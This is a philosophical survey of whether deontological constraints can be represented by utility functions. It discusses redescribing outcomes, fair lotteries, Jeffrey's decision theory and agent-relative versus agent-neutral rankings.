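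Some philosophers think I ought not to raise my left arm, since dreadful things would happen if I did. Others think I ought to raise it, because I ought to raise both arms. The two sides agree completely about how the outcomes rank but disagree about what I ought to do. By contrast, people who agree that water is at 100°C can't disagree about its temperature in Fahrenheit. Dreier could say that the two sides must actually rank the outcomes differently, but Nair argues that this would attribute a very implausible ranking to one side.

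### Which explains which

Suppose everyone agrees that Abe ought to keep his promise and that the outcome in which he keeps it ranks higher for him. The ranking could explain why the act is right, or the act's rightness could explain the ranking. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross, two early opponents of utilitarianism, thought that if broken promises are bad at all, they are bad only because it is wrong to break a promise.

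If we copy the ranking from a theory's verdicts, Carritt and Ross seem to be right about it. Hurley calls such a ranking an "explanatory fifth wheel", since we could remove it and still have the whole explanation. Portmore pointed out to him that this does not follow merely from how we *learn* the ranking. You might learn that a child has an infection only by noticing her fever, although the infection causes the fever. Similarly, we might discover what Abe ought to prefer by asking what he ought to do, even if the preference explains the duty. Hurley accepts the distinction, but observes that the recipe for consequentializing does not ensure that the ranking explains anything.

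Christopher Howard makes a more specific complaint. If the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth, the natural explanation is that you must refuse because of the sixth person, who isn't there for you to use. According to Howard, a consequentializer has to say that you must refuse because you ought to prefer an outcome in which you yourself haven't killed anyone. With five people about to die, that explanation makes you sound self-indulgent.

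Portmore answers that the consequentializer's explanation can also start with the victim. Because the victim is a person, you have a duty to respect him, and so you ought to prefer not using him as a means, even to save the five. The outcome in which you refuse therefore ranks higher for you, and this makes it wrong to kill him. Howard had argued that because your reasons come from the value of the victim, they do not come from your preferences about outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia rejects this inference, since your reasons can come from preferences that themselves come from the victim's value.

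Portmore would say that the last step before the verdict makes a theory consequentialist, even if he now seems to be a Kantian. For comparison, a believer might think that acts are right because God wills them, and that God wills us to maximise pleasure. She would agree with a utilitarian about every act. But if she became convinced that God willed us to torture children for fun, she would have to conclude that this was right, and the utilitarian would not.

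Portmore's answer succeeds against the charge that the agent must care about himself instead of the victim, but it leaves open why the explanation needs a preference at all. If the sixth person's status gives you a duty to respect him, that already seems enough to make killing him wrong. Hurley, in *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, makes a more general objection. He thinks that philosophers who focus on outcomes replace reasons to act with reasons to bring it about that one acts. On his view, the concern with clean hands comes from this replacement. If murder is a bad thing to *do*, everybody has a reason not to do it. Worrying especially about one's own murders looks fussy only when we redescribe murder as a bad thing to *happen*.

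A utility function can represent a person's choices whatever the reasons for them. One person may refuse the mafia out of respect for the victim and another because he is squeamish about blood. If they would make the same choices among all prospects, the same function represents them both.

### When the verdicts are enough

Someone who wants to predict whether these two will kill the sixth person needs only the function. So does an adviser whose client has already decided how much each consideration matters and wants help with a complicated choice. Colyvan, Cox and Steele have purposes like these in mind. They add that building a model forces deontologists to face questions they tend to neglect, such as whether a duty is relative to a time as well as to an agent.

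Andrew Schroeder thinks that deontologists can ask most of these questions without consequentializing, and that some are misleading. For example, Colyvan and his colleagues ask how to rank an act that has an even chance of fulfilling an obligation and an even chance of being morally neutral. For a Kantian who evaluates the principle on which a person acts, the act either fulfils the obligation or doesn't, whatever happens next. Schroeder is more sympathetic to Lazar's narrower project of handling risk.

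He also warns that a framework can influence advice even when it could, in theory, accommodate any value. Health economists compare treatments using disability-adjusted life years, a measure of a population's health. In its simplest form, the measure ignores how health is distributed. In a major article on its design, Christopher Murray proposed adjusting it for ethical values only where there was a near-consensus. He cited considerable evidence that most people care about distribution, but found the evidence too conflicting and left distribution out, although the mathematics didn't require him to. The simplest version had become the default, and officials often rely on such figures without knowing what they omit.

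A single ranking can also leave out moral differences that matter after the choice. Consider a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many deontologists would say she acts wrongly but brings about a better outcome than if she had respected those wishes. Now consider someone who gives slightly less to charity than he should. If we rank all permissible acts above all wrong ones, these two acts may end up next to each other, just below the permissible ones. But we may want to treat them differently when deciding whom to punish or forgive. To tell them apart, we need to know separately how good the outcome was and whether the act broke a constraint.

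Reasons matter most when we have to extend someone's values to a new case. We start with verdicts on a few cases, and our verdict on the next one depends on our reasons for the earlier ones. Two theories that give the same verdicts in every possible world will agree on any new case, however unusual, but nobody starts with a complete list of those verdicts.

Suppose Abe, Bert and Carl all made their promises to the same woman, and Abe cannot reach her. She will be let down once if he breaks his promise and twice if he keeps it. If Abe keeps promises because he is responsible for his own conduct, he should keep this one too. If he keeps them because of what he owes to the person he promised, he might decide to break this one, since she would presumably rather be let down once. The −10/−1 function gives keeping it the higher utility, but only because we chose those numbers without considering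 who the promises were made to.

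## How finely may an outcome be described?

Abe's −10/−1 function can represent his attitude to promises because the outcome includes who broke which promise. Many people also care about fair procedures, free choice and good manners, all of which depend on how a result comes about. To fit these process values into a utility function, we have to add more detail to the description of the outcome, such as the chances people had or the alternatives somebody turned down. But if we may add any detail we like, saying that someone maximises a utility function is no longer informative.

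### A coin toss between equals

A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have an equal right to it. The doctor doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose either patient herself. This version of the case comes from *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015). Diamond (1967) used the original, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, to argue against John Harsanyi's form of utilitarianism, which implies that giving the kidney to Ann, giving it to Bob and tossing a coin are equally good.

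The doctor's preferences violate independence. She is indifferent between Ann getting the kidney and Bob getting it, so under independence she should still be indifferent when each is combined with the same half-chance that Bob gets it. The first combination is the coin toss and the second is Bob getting the kidney for certain, but she prefers the toss. No utility function over who gets the kidney can represent this preference, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, and an average can't be higher than both.

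The usual solution is to count "Ann gets the kidney by a fair lottery" and "Ann gets it outright" as different outcomes, and likewise for Bob. If each outright outcome has a utility of 1, each lottery outcome 1.1, and the outcome in which nobody gets the kidney 0, then the toss is worth 1.1 and the doctor prefers it. This doesn't violate independence, because the toss is no longer a mixture of the two outright outcomes.

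These numbers also apply to new cases. If the delay from tossing a coin might spoil the kidney, the doctor should toss only if the chance that the kidney stays usable is more than 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, suggest the more general explanation that chances are valuable in themselves and have diminishing marginal value. A 50 per cent chance of a kidney is then worth more than half as much as a kidney. For example, if the value of a chance is its square root, a 50 per cent chance for each of two patients is worth about 1.41 in total, while certainty for one and no chance for the other is worth 1. A lottery that gives Ann a 90 per cent chance and Bob 10 per cent is worth about 1.26, which is better than no lottery but worse than a fair one. The label "by a fair lottery" does not capture this difference. Bradley and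 Stefánsson leave open whether we should add the chances to the outcome or give up the principle that the doctor violates.

### The mother who will not toss again

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. Like the doctor, she would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then points out that his mother could toss again instead of giving Abigail the treat, and that she has just shown that she prefers tossing. She refuses because he has already had his chance.

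Benjamin's argument depends on the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, which decision theorists also call consequentialism. If an outcome is just a matter of who gets the treat, his mother violates this principle. To obey it, she would have to toss again after every toss, and neither child would ever get the treat. If the outcome includes the history, she faces a different choice after the toss than before it, because she can now either give Abigail the treat as the result of a fair lottery or override that result by tossing again.

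Bradley and Stefánsson explain that a second toss would be unfair because giving Benjamin the treat after tails and tossing again after heads makes his overall chance three quarters and Abigail's one quarter. Another explanation, which they consider compatible with theirs, is that the treat belongs to Abigail once the coin has landed heads.

The mother also has a reason to avoid free information. If she sees how the coin landed before she decides which child gets heads, she can no longer use it to treat them fairly. Someone who cared only about which child got the treat would have no reason to avoid looking.

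The case is harder when the toss wastes some of the treat. Suppose a third child, Rosa, could have the whole treat, whereas the winner of a toss between Abigail and Benjamin would get a crumb less. The mother might prefer the toss because it spreads the chances more evenly. But once the coin has landed, it may seem better to avoid the waste and give Rosa the whole treat. If the mother can foresee this, tossing seems pointless.

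Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the toss benefits Abigail and Benjamin by giving each of them a chance, and that the mother would destroy this benefit if she ignored the result. This is plausible here because neither child really had a chance if she was never going to honour the result, though it may sound odd that a later choice can destroy an earlier benefit.

### The polite guest

Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people's preferences can depend on the process of choice, including who does the choosing. A guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she won't rush to take it herself. She sits in the same chair either way. In Sen's terms, the culmination outcome, or final result, is the same, but the comprehensive outcome, which includes the process, is different.

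In another of his examples, a host offers a guest a bowl with one apple in it. The guest wants the apple but leaves it because it is the last one. If there had been two, he would have taken one. He therefore violates Sen's condition α, which requires that an acceptable item stay acceptable when we remove others from the menu.

Suppose someone takes an apple when there are two in the bowl but declines when there is only one. A utility function over culmination outcomes, which include only what the person ends up with, would have to rank having an apple both above and below having none. A utility function can represent these choices if we count taking the last apple and taking one of two as different outcomes.

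Sen thinks it is helpful, even essential, to include actions and violated rights among the consequences. But he believes that judging an act by its consequences, however broadly we define them, can still differ from a deontological assessment that takes consequences into account. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, replies that we can remove any such difference by including in the consequences whatever the deontologist considers relevant. He accepts that this makes consequentialism a tautology, which acquires content only when we specify what counts as a consequence. He would rather philosophers debated what to include than whether to be consequentialists.

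### A utility function for any behaviour

It is easy to see how the tautology arises. For each menu *A*, let *C*(*A*) be the set of alternatives that an agent would accept, and assume there is always at least one. Describe the outcome of choosing *x* from *A* as "*x*, chosen from *A*", and define

*u*(*x*, *A*) = 1 if *x* is in *C*(*A*), and 0 if it is not.

On every menu, this function gives the highest utility to exactly the alternatives the agent would accept. It can represent equally well the polite guest and a guest who takes an apple only when the number of apples is prime. It can also represent permissions that vary with the menu, as in Horton's case, but not a moral dilemma.

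In a 2018 essay, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a version of this argument for whole histories. For any policy, meaning a rule that specifies what an agent will do after each possible sequence of events, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent always acts as the policy prescribes, and 0 to all others. Following the policy then gives the agent an expected utility of 1, the maximum, whatever the probabilities are. Even a robot that does nothing but twitch maximises expected utility if the histories in which it always twitches have a utility of 1 and all others have a utility of 0.

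Like utilities copied from a theory's verdicts, these functions are no use for prediction or advice. The doctor's function is useful because we could work out from a few of her preferences about kidneys and coins how large a risk of spoiling the kidney she should accept.

The same constructions cause trouble for coherence arguments, which try to show that people who don't maximise expected utility will do badly by their own standards. Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility theory with an argument of this kind. Suppose a woman prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C*, and *C* to *A*. If she starts with *A*, she should be willing to trade it for *C*, and then *C* for *B*. Since she prefers *A* to *B*, she should also pay a small sum to get *A* back, which leaves her with what she started with but less money.

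This is a loss only if ending up with *A* is the same outcome, apart from the money, as having had *A* all along. If outcomes are whole histories, she could say that she wanted to make those three trades and that the small sum was a fair price for them. That preference would be strange, but the axioms allow it.

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety, posed a dilemma for coherence arguments in a 2019 essay. If preferences are about states of the world, the arguments rule out too much, because an agent may reasonably care about how it gets from one state to another. If preferences are about whole trajectories, or histories, any behaviour is coherent. For example, a hiker who spends a day walking up a mountain and back to her car seems irrational if she cares only about where she ends up, but not if she wanted the walk.

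Ngo's criticism is right about what behaviour alone can show, but it matters less if we already know something about what the agent wants. If the woman tells us that she doesn't care about trading and wants only *A*, *B* or *C*, she has lost money by her own standards. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) makes a related point about independence, arguing that people may value prospects in their own right as well as for their possible outcomes. If the doctor values the toss itself, we can't show that she is irrational by pointing out that her choices gain her no kidneys.

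### Broome's limit

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposes a limit on redescription, which is that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. It is rational to care whether Ann got the kidney by a fair lottery or through favouritism, so those outcomes count as different. It seems irrational to care whether the number of apples in a bowl was prime, so outcomes that differ only in that way would count as the same.

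Broome's example is Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular. He can reply that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. On Broome's principle, this reply succeeds only if it is rational to care about the difference, which it may be if turning down the mountains really is cowardly.

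The Allais paradox is a harder test. There are a hundred tickets in a draw, and people choose first between L1 and L2 and then between L3 and L4:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| L2 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| L3 | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
| L4 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

Many people choose L2 over L1 and L3 over L4. Tickets 35 to 100 give the same prize in both lotteries of each pair, so they don't affect which lottery has the higher expected utility. Preferring L2 to L1 then requires 34*u*(£2,400) to be greater than *u*(£0) + 33*u*(£2,500), and preferring L3 to L4 requires it to be smaller.

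One explanation is regret. If you choose L1 and draw ticket 1, you get nothing when you could have had £2,400 for certain. If you choose L3 and get nothing, you would probably have got nothing anyway. Broome and others therefore suggest describing the first outcome as "nothing, with regret". But Leonard Savage, who developed a version of expected utility theory based on degrees of belief, thought that people who choose L2 and L3 are making a mistake. If he was right, the outcomes are the same and these people are irrational. To apply Broome's principle, we have to decide whether it is reasonable to mind what you could have had.

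What the principle excludes depends on who decides what it is rational to care about. If each agent decides for herself, it excludes almost nothing, because someone who prefers one outcome to another will usually think she has a reason. The decision theorist could decide instead, but then her theory is no longer a neutral account of consistency. Broome accepts this loss of neutrality. He argues that requiring only consistent preferences is not enough, because the axioms exclude hardly any choices until we add requirements about what it is rational to prefer.

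A utilitarian may think it irrational for Abe to care whether he or Bert breaks a promise. If that is right, Broome's principle counts the two outcomes as the same, and the −10/−1 function is illegitimate because it gives them different numbers. A deontologist will say that the difference is a good reason for a preference. They would have to settle this disagreement before they could agree on whether a utility function represents Abe's values.

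Broome's principle is also better suited to judging someone's values than to describing them. Suppose a superstitious man thinks a coin-toss lottery is fair only if the coin is tossed left-handed. Broome would probably not let us distinguish outcomes by which hand tossed the coin, but we need that distinction to predict what the man will do.

In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson add that if we describe an outcome as "fair", we also have to explain what about the lottery makes the outcome fair. Otherwise we can make any preference fit a utility function by inventing a property and adding it to the description.

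### Lotteries that cannot exist

Even a distinction that everyone finds reasonable can conflict with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem's assumption that the agent has preferences over all the prospects we can build from her outcomes. If one outcome is "Ann gets the kidney by a fair lottery", then one prospect gives this outcome with certainty. But if Ann was certain to get the kidney, the lottery wasn't fair. Another prospect gives a 90 per cent chance of "Ann gets it by a fair lottery" and a 10 per cent chance of "Bob gets it by a fair lottery", which is also impossible.

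Savage's theory has the same problem. It requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, including one that assigns "Ann gets it by a fair lottery" whether the coin lands heads or tails. Broome calls this the rectangular field assumption and acknowledges that it conflicts with his way of describing outcomes.

Hammond derives independence from assumptions about decision trees, which are diagrams of the choices and chance events a person may face. He assumes that only consequences matter, and that a person's choices at a later point in the tree are the same whether we consider the whole tree or only what remains of it. He also assumes that his theory applies to every logically possible finite tree, with any consequences at the ends of the branches. Adding continuity gives him expected utility. But if "received by a fair lottery" is a consequence, some of these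 trees end with it even though they contain no lottery. The broad notion of consequence that he recommends to deontologists therefore conflicts with the range of trees his proof needs.

We could ask the doctor to imagine the impossible prospects and say which she prefers, but it isn't clear what her answers would mean, since she could never face the choice. If we leave these prospects out, the standard proof no longer works, though we may still be able to measure some of her utilities. For example, we can offer her a choice between giving Ann the kidney outright and a gamble with a 10/11 chance that the toss goes ahead and a 1/11 chance that nobody gets the kidney. If she is indifferent, the toss is worth 1.1, as before.

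But this determines only the average utility of the two lottery outcomes. Because Ann and Bob always have equal chances before a fair toss, utilities of 1.5 for Ann winning and 0.7 for Bob winning would predict the same choices between prospects as 1.1 for each. So the theorem's guarantee that utilities are unique except for their scale and zero point no longer holds.

The same thing happens when we include the menu in the outcome. The polite guest can never choose between "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples", because no bowl offers both, so the function that assigned 1 to whatever he accepted could fit any behaviour. Comparisons between outcomes from different menus would restrict the numbers, but his choices can't reveal those comparisons.

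### Jeffrey's alternative

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory avoids the impossible lotteries by dropping the division into acts, states and outcomes. In his theory, people have preferences between propositions, which are things that can be true or false, and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the possible worlds in which it is true, weighted by how likely each of them is if the proposition is true:

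Des(*A*) = Des(*w*₁) × Prob(*w*₁ | *A*) + Des(*w*₂) × Prob(*w*₂ | *A*) + …

"Ann gets the kidney by a fair lottery, and there was no lottery" isn't true in any possible world, so it has no desirability and nobody has to rank it. If T is the proposition that the doctor tosses the coin and follows the result, then

Des(T) = ½ Des(Ann gets it and T) + ½ Des(Bob gets it and T).

The theory doesn't require "Ann gets it and T" to be exactly as desirable as "Ann gets it", so the doctor can prefer the toss without violating any of Jeffrey's axioms.

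Jeffrey's theory also makes it less important to find the right level of detail. In Savage's theory, a description of an outcome must include everything that matters to the agent, or following the calculation may lead to a bad choice. Few people can describe their choices so thoroughly. In Jeffrey's theory, a vague proposition has the average desirability of the more specific ones it covers. Suppose the doctor hears that Ann got the kidney, and thinks she is equally likely to have won it by a toss or been given it outright. On the earlier numbers, the news has a desirability of 1.05, halfway between 1.1 and 1. However we divide a proposition into more specific ones, the average is the same.

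Preferences that satisfy the axioms of Jeffrey's theory usually fit more than one combination of probabilities and desirabilities, so we can infer less from them about how strongly the agent wants things. The theory also doesn't limit what the agent may care about, so we could still represent Shah's twitching robot by giving a desirability of 1 to the worlds in which it always twitches and 0 to the rest.

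Bradley and Stefánsson explain why the toss matters by extending the theory to include propositions about what would have happened if things had gone differently. The lottery is then the proposition that Ann would get the kidney if the coin landed heads and Bob would get it if it landed tails. Suppose the coin lands heads and Ann gets the kidney. Bob had a chance if he would have got it after tails, but not if Ann would have got it anyway. The doctor can prefer the situation where Bob had a chance without our adding a special property called fairness. The same method works for the Allais paradox, where getting nothing is worse if you would have had £2,400 by choosing differently. Stefánsson (2015) calls this approach a form of modal consequentialism, on which the value of what happens often depends on what could have happened.

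This also helps explain what expected utility theory assumes. Given the rest of Jeffrey's theory, Bradley and Stefánsson show that maximising expected utility requires exactly two further conditions. One is separability, their general term for conditions like independence, and the other is what they call ethical actualism, the claim that only what actually happens matters. Many economists and philosophers have treated these as a single idea. The economist Paul Samuelson, for example, defended a form of independence by arguing that because a coin that lands heads doesn't also land tails, what you would have got from tails shouldn't affect how you compare the prizes for heads.

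The doctor rejects ethical actualism, because she cares about what Bob would have got if the coin had landed tails. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that her preferences maximise desirability but not expected utility. Someone who includes facts about what would have happened in the outcome can still call her desirability function a utility function, since the doctor chooses the act with the highest average desirability.

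### Caring only about consequences

A person can lack a utility function over consequences even when the consequences include everything she cares about. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* (Perea 2025) shows that this can occur in games, where what happens depends on several people's choices.

He begins with an example in which you are arguing with a friend, Barbara. You have decided to leave the room, and you will slam the door if you think she would have started shouting had you stayed, and close it quietly otherwise. Your preference between slamming and not slamming depends only on consequences if they include what Barbara would have done, but not if they include only what people actually do.

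Perea then defines two ways of caring only about consequences. On the weaker definition, your preference between two strategies, or plans of action, depends only on how likely each strategy is to lead to each consequence. On the stronger definition, there is a utility function over consequences, and you prefer whichever strategy has the higher expected utility. The stronger definition implies the weaker one, but not vice versa.

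His counterexample is a game with three players. One of them has three plans, P, Q and R, and the other two can act in four combinations. Each cell gives the consequence, from *z*₁ to *z*₈, followed by a number that represents the first player's preferences:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | *z*₁ (−1) | *z*₃ (0) | *z*₁ (1) | *z*₄ (0) |
| Q | *z*₅ (0) | *z*₂ (0) | *z*₆ (0) | *z*₂ (0) |
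| R | *z*₇ (0) | *z*₇ (0) | *z*₈ (0) | *z*₈ (0) |

Whatever the player believes about the others, she prefers the plan whose numbers have the highest average. These preferences satisfy the weaker definition because the probabilities of the consequences of any two plans determine exactly what she believes. With P and R, for example, the probabilities that P leads to *z*₃ and *z*₄ are the probabilities of cases 2 and 4. R leads to *z*₇ in cases 1 and 2, so subtracting the probability of case 2 from the probability of *z*₇ gives the probability of case 1, and what remains is the probability of case 3. Her preference between two plans therefore can't change unless the probabilities of their consequences change.

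But she has no utility function over the consequences. If she is sure of case 1, she prefers R to P, so *z*₇ must have a higher utility than *z*₁. If she is sure of case 3, she prefers P to R, so *z*₁ must have a higher utility than *z*₈. So *z*₇ must have a higher utility than *z*₈. In case 2, however, she is indifferent between Q and R, so *z*₂ and *z*₇ must have equal utilities. The same is true of *z*₂ and *z*₈ in case 4. Then *z*₇ and *z*₈ must also have equal utilities, which is a contradiction.

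Someone who could face every possible prospect would have to choose between *z*₇ for certain and *z*₈ for certain, and the conflict would make her preferences circular. The player never faces that choice, because both consequences come from the same plan in different cases. As with the fair lottery, the problem arises because the agent can compare only a limited range of prospects.

Perea also proves that the two definitions agree in many simpler games. They agree if the player has only two strategies, if everyone can see all the earlier moves, or if there are only two players and each remembers what they did and knew. (He assumes that the player maximises expected utility in the broad sense, with numbers that may depend on everyone's strategies, and that none of her strategies is at least as good as another under every belief and better under some.)

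In the counterexample, P leads to *z*₁ in both case 1 and case 3, and the players make the same moves, but the number is −1 in one case and 1 in the other. The cases differ only in what the third player would have done if the first had chosen R. If we include that in the consequences, as we did with Barbara's shouting, the numbers in the table are themselves a utility function.

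## One function for everyone, or one for each agent

Abe's −10/−1 function weights his own broken promises ten times as heavily as anyone else's, so Bert can't use it, however finely we describe the outcomes. But the same moral rules seem to apply to everyone, so we might expect a single function that gives an outcome the same number whoever is choosing.

One way to build such a function is to count rights violations, whoever commits them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick calls this a "utilitarianism of rights", because it keeps the utilitarian's aim of achieving the best total and changes only what is counted. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, sees nothing odd in a consequentialist who wants constraints to be respected as widely as possible. But someone with this aim will kill one innocent person to stop somebody else from killing two. Nozick thinks rights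 are instead side constraints, which limit what each of us may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing rights violations.

### Two people and two worlds

Brown uses two worlds to show that no shared ranking can give everybody this constraint. Suppose that Abe but not Bert violates a right in the first world, and Bert but not Abe violates one in the second. If Abe has to choose between these worlds, he must choose the second, whereas Bert would have to choose the first. A shared utility function would therefore have to give each world a higher number than the other.

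Two people seldom face exactly the same choice, and Brown admits that the argument fails if they never do. A case from Mark Schroeder doesn't have this limitation. Nathan Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, sets it out as follows. Hans, Franz and Jens can each kill an innocent person to prevent the other two from killing. Assume that one killing is always better than that same killing plus another. A shared ranking then has to satisfy four requirements:

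- Hans must not kill, so "Jens and Franz kill" ranks above "Hans kills".
- An extra killing makes things worse, so "Hans kills" ranks above "Hans and Franz kill".
- Jens must not kill, so "Hans and Franz kill" ranks above "Jens kills".
- An extra killing makes things worse, so "Jens kills" ranks above "Jens and Franz kill".

The ranking is circular, since it places "Jens and Franz kill" above itself. We can avoid this by letting each person have his own ranking or by giving up some assumption about how killings compare.

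### A ranking for each agent

Amartya Sen, Michael Smith and Portmore all let the ranking vary from person to person. Sen arrived at this view partly through an objection to Nozick. In *Rights and Agency* (1982), he imagines a gang planning to beat up a shopkeeper called Ali. Ali's friend Donna can warn him only by breaking into Charles's room to find out where Ali has gone. If rights are only side constraints, she must respect Charles's privacy and let the gang beat Ali up. Sen thinks she should break in, so he counts rights violations among the things that make outcomes worse. He also lets the evaluation depend on the evaluator's position, so that someone who commits a violation can rank the outcome lower than a bystander would.

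Pettit reserves the word "consequentialism" for theories with neutral values, but he describes constraints in much the same way. He thinks someone who insists on showing respect herself, instead of promoting respect overall, is in effect promoting an agent-relative good, namely her own respectful treatment of others.

Even if each person maximises something different, they may in a sense share a goal. Brown credits Michael Smith with the comparison to two runners who both want to win a race. They have the same goal, although each can achieve it only by beating the other. Similarly, Abe and Bert could both aim to do what is best relative to the agent.

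Brown makes this precise by ranking pairs, each made up of a world and a person. If only violations matter, the pair (*w*, Abe) ranks at least as high as (*v*, Bert) when Abe violates no more rights in *w* than Bert does in *v*. To find out what Abe may do, we compare only the pairs that contain Abe.

Brown proves that a ranking of this kind is never the only one that fits the verdicts. Abe can choose between (*w*, Abe) and (*v*, Abe), but nobody can choose between (*w*, Abe) and (*v*, Bert). So we can take any ranking that fits the verdicts and move all of Abe's pairs above all of Bert's, or all of them below, and the verdicts stay the same as long as we keep the order within each man's pairs. These two new rankings differ from each other, so at least one of them differs from the original.

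Brown concludes that agent-relative theories can't be consequentialist, because on these theories there is no single thing, the good, that we all ought to maximise. This matters much less for representing each person's values than for defining consequentialism. We can add 1,000 to all of Abe's utilities and leave Bert's alone, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem already leaves the zero point and unit of each person's scale arbitrary. The lack of a common scale for comparing their utilities is a problem only for someone who has to weigh Abe's constraint against Bert's, such as an official who can help only one of them keep his word.

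### Making the prevented killings matter less

In *Agent-neutral deontology*, Dougherty (2011) argues that moral constraints don't require agents to have a special concern with their own acts. Suppose the mafia will kill two strangers unless you kill a third. Deontologists think you must refuse. Dougherty suggests that a bystander should also want you to refuse, and should even stop you from killing if she can. You and the bystander could then share the aim that nobody kills to prevent more killings by others.

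We can write this aim into a single ranking by making a killing worse when it prevents other killings. For example:

*u*(outcome) = −10 × (killings that prevent more killings by others) − 1 × (all other killings)

The total is −10 if you kill the third stranger and −2 if you refuse. The bystander gets the same numbers, so everybody agrees that you should refuse. Dougherty finds it attractive for a moral community to agree in this way about what each person should do. This agreement also answers the complaint that deontologists only want to keep their own hands clean, since everyone else objects to the killing as much as the agent does. He doesn't believe killings differ in value like this, but he doesn't find the idea absurd, because many people already think whether an act is permissible depends on how it causes or prevents other acts.

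In *Is Agent-Neutral Deontology Possible?*, Hammerton (2017) replies with a case in which Tom and Mary are each about to kill someone to prevent more killings. You can stop both only by committing a killing of the same kind yourself, perhaps because seeing it would horrify them into giving up. Suppose Tom and Mary would each prevent two killings, so those four go ahead if you stop them. On the numbers above, killing then scores −10 − 4 = −14 and refusing scores −20, so you should kill, which a constraint is supposed to forbid. We could add a heavier penalty for killings that prevent preventive killings, but then the same problem arises one level up, and so on without end.

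In correspondence with Hammerton, Dougherty suggested a repair. If one killing would prevent others, everyone should aim to avoid that killing, at whatever level it occurs. This covers the case of Tom and Mary, but Hammerton gives another. You and Ethel both want Joe dead, and you share a car. Tonight you must leave the keys in one of two places. If you leave them in the first, Ethel will find them tomorrow and drive off to kill Joe. If you leave them in the second, you will find them, give in to temptation and kill him yourself. Neither killing would prevent the other in the relevant sense, since each killer simply has the opportunity and wants Joe dead. The repaired rule therefore doesn't determine where you should leave the keys.

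Hammerton thinks a deontologist has to say that you should leave them for Ethel. Abe's kind of function gives the same result, because it assigns −1 if Ethel kills Joe and −10 if you do. Hammerton may overstate how obvious it is that Joe's murder is worse, even for you, when you are the murderer.

 

A shared utility function can represent the values of someone who doesn't care which of you kills Joe, but someone who would hide the keys from herself needs her own function.

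Kieran Setiya defends a neutral view by considering what bystanders should want. In a passage quoted in *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017), he writes that when you should not harm one person to benefit others, "you should not want others to do so either". If he is right, bystanders, like Abe, should prefer that Abe keep his promise while Bert and Carl break theirs. *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021) likewise rejects the view that an agent should prefer to respect a constraint while everyone watching should prefer that he violate it.

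A reply, *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints* (2021), argues that this account misses some features of constraints, and that in one of the disputed cases the agent's neutral reason derives from a relative one. Abe's case illustrates the general idea. A bystander might hope that Abe keeps his promise because it is his to keep. The two would then have the same preference in this case, but that wouldn't show that the constraint itself is neutral.

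### Outcomes seen from the inside

Howard keeps value agent-neutral by changing what counts as an outcome. He starts from the fact that what someone ought to do can depend on how she thinks of the people involved. In his example, aliens are about to destroy the world, and Lois Lane's phone has enough battery for one call. She can ring Superman or her colleague Clark Kent, and doesn't know that they are the same man. She thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that whichever man she rings will arrive and a 1 per cent chance that the other will. If she values Superman's arrival at 10 and Clark's at 1, ringing Superman has an expected value of 9.91 and ringing Clark has an expected value of 1.09. She should therefore ring Superman, even though the same man will come either way.

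According to Howard, thinking "I kill someone" differs in a similar way from thinking "Hans kills someone", even if the thinker is Hans. Philosophers call the first-person kind of thought *de se*. Only Hans can think of his own killing in this way, so Jens and Franz never have to consider the outcome "I kill" as Hans thinks of it.

We can then put all these first-person killings at the bottom of one ranking. Hans ranks "I kill" below "Jens and Franz kill", so he refuses to kill, and the other two do the same. Klaus, a bystander, can still rank one killing above two. The circle disappears because Hans's "I kill" and Klaus's "Hans kills" are different outcomes.

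This means that the same killing has a lower value when the killer thinks of it as his own. Howard accepts that this is odd, but argues that every theory with constraints is odd in the same way. "Never kill" means "never kill anyone yourself". If a man has forgotten that he wrote a certain article, a rule that forbids the article's author to kill gives him no guidance, even though it applies to him.

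Howard also accepts that his view and the agent-relative view are formally interchangeable. We can give Hans his own function over shared outcomes, or use a shared function over outcomes that differ from person to person, and Hans's options get the same numbers either way. Using a shared function doesn't make the ranking unique, since nobody ever chooses between Hans's "I kill" and Jens's "I kill", and we could rank either above the other without changing a verdict. Howard also says that a policy-maker can't add up these first-person values, because she thinks of everybody else's acts from the outside.

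### Neutral values in separate accounts

Deontologists might prefer to say that a lie is equally bad whoever tells it, but that each person has to answer only for her own. Schuessler (2020) takes this view in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*. He compares moral agents to managers in a firm who each look after one client's account. The money belongs to the firm and is worth the same in every account, but a manager must not run up losses in her own account to prevent larger losses in a colleague's.

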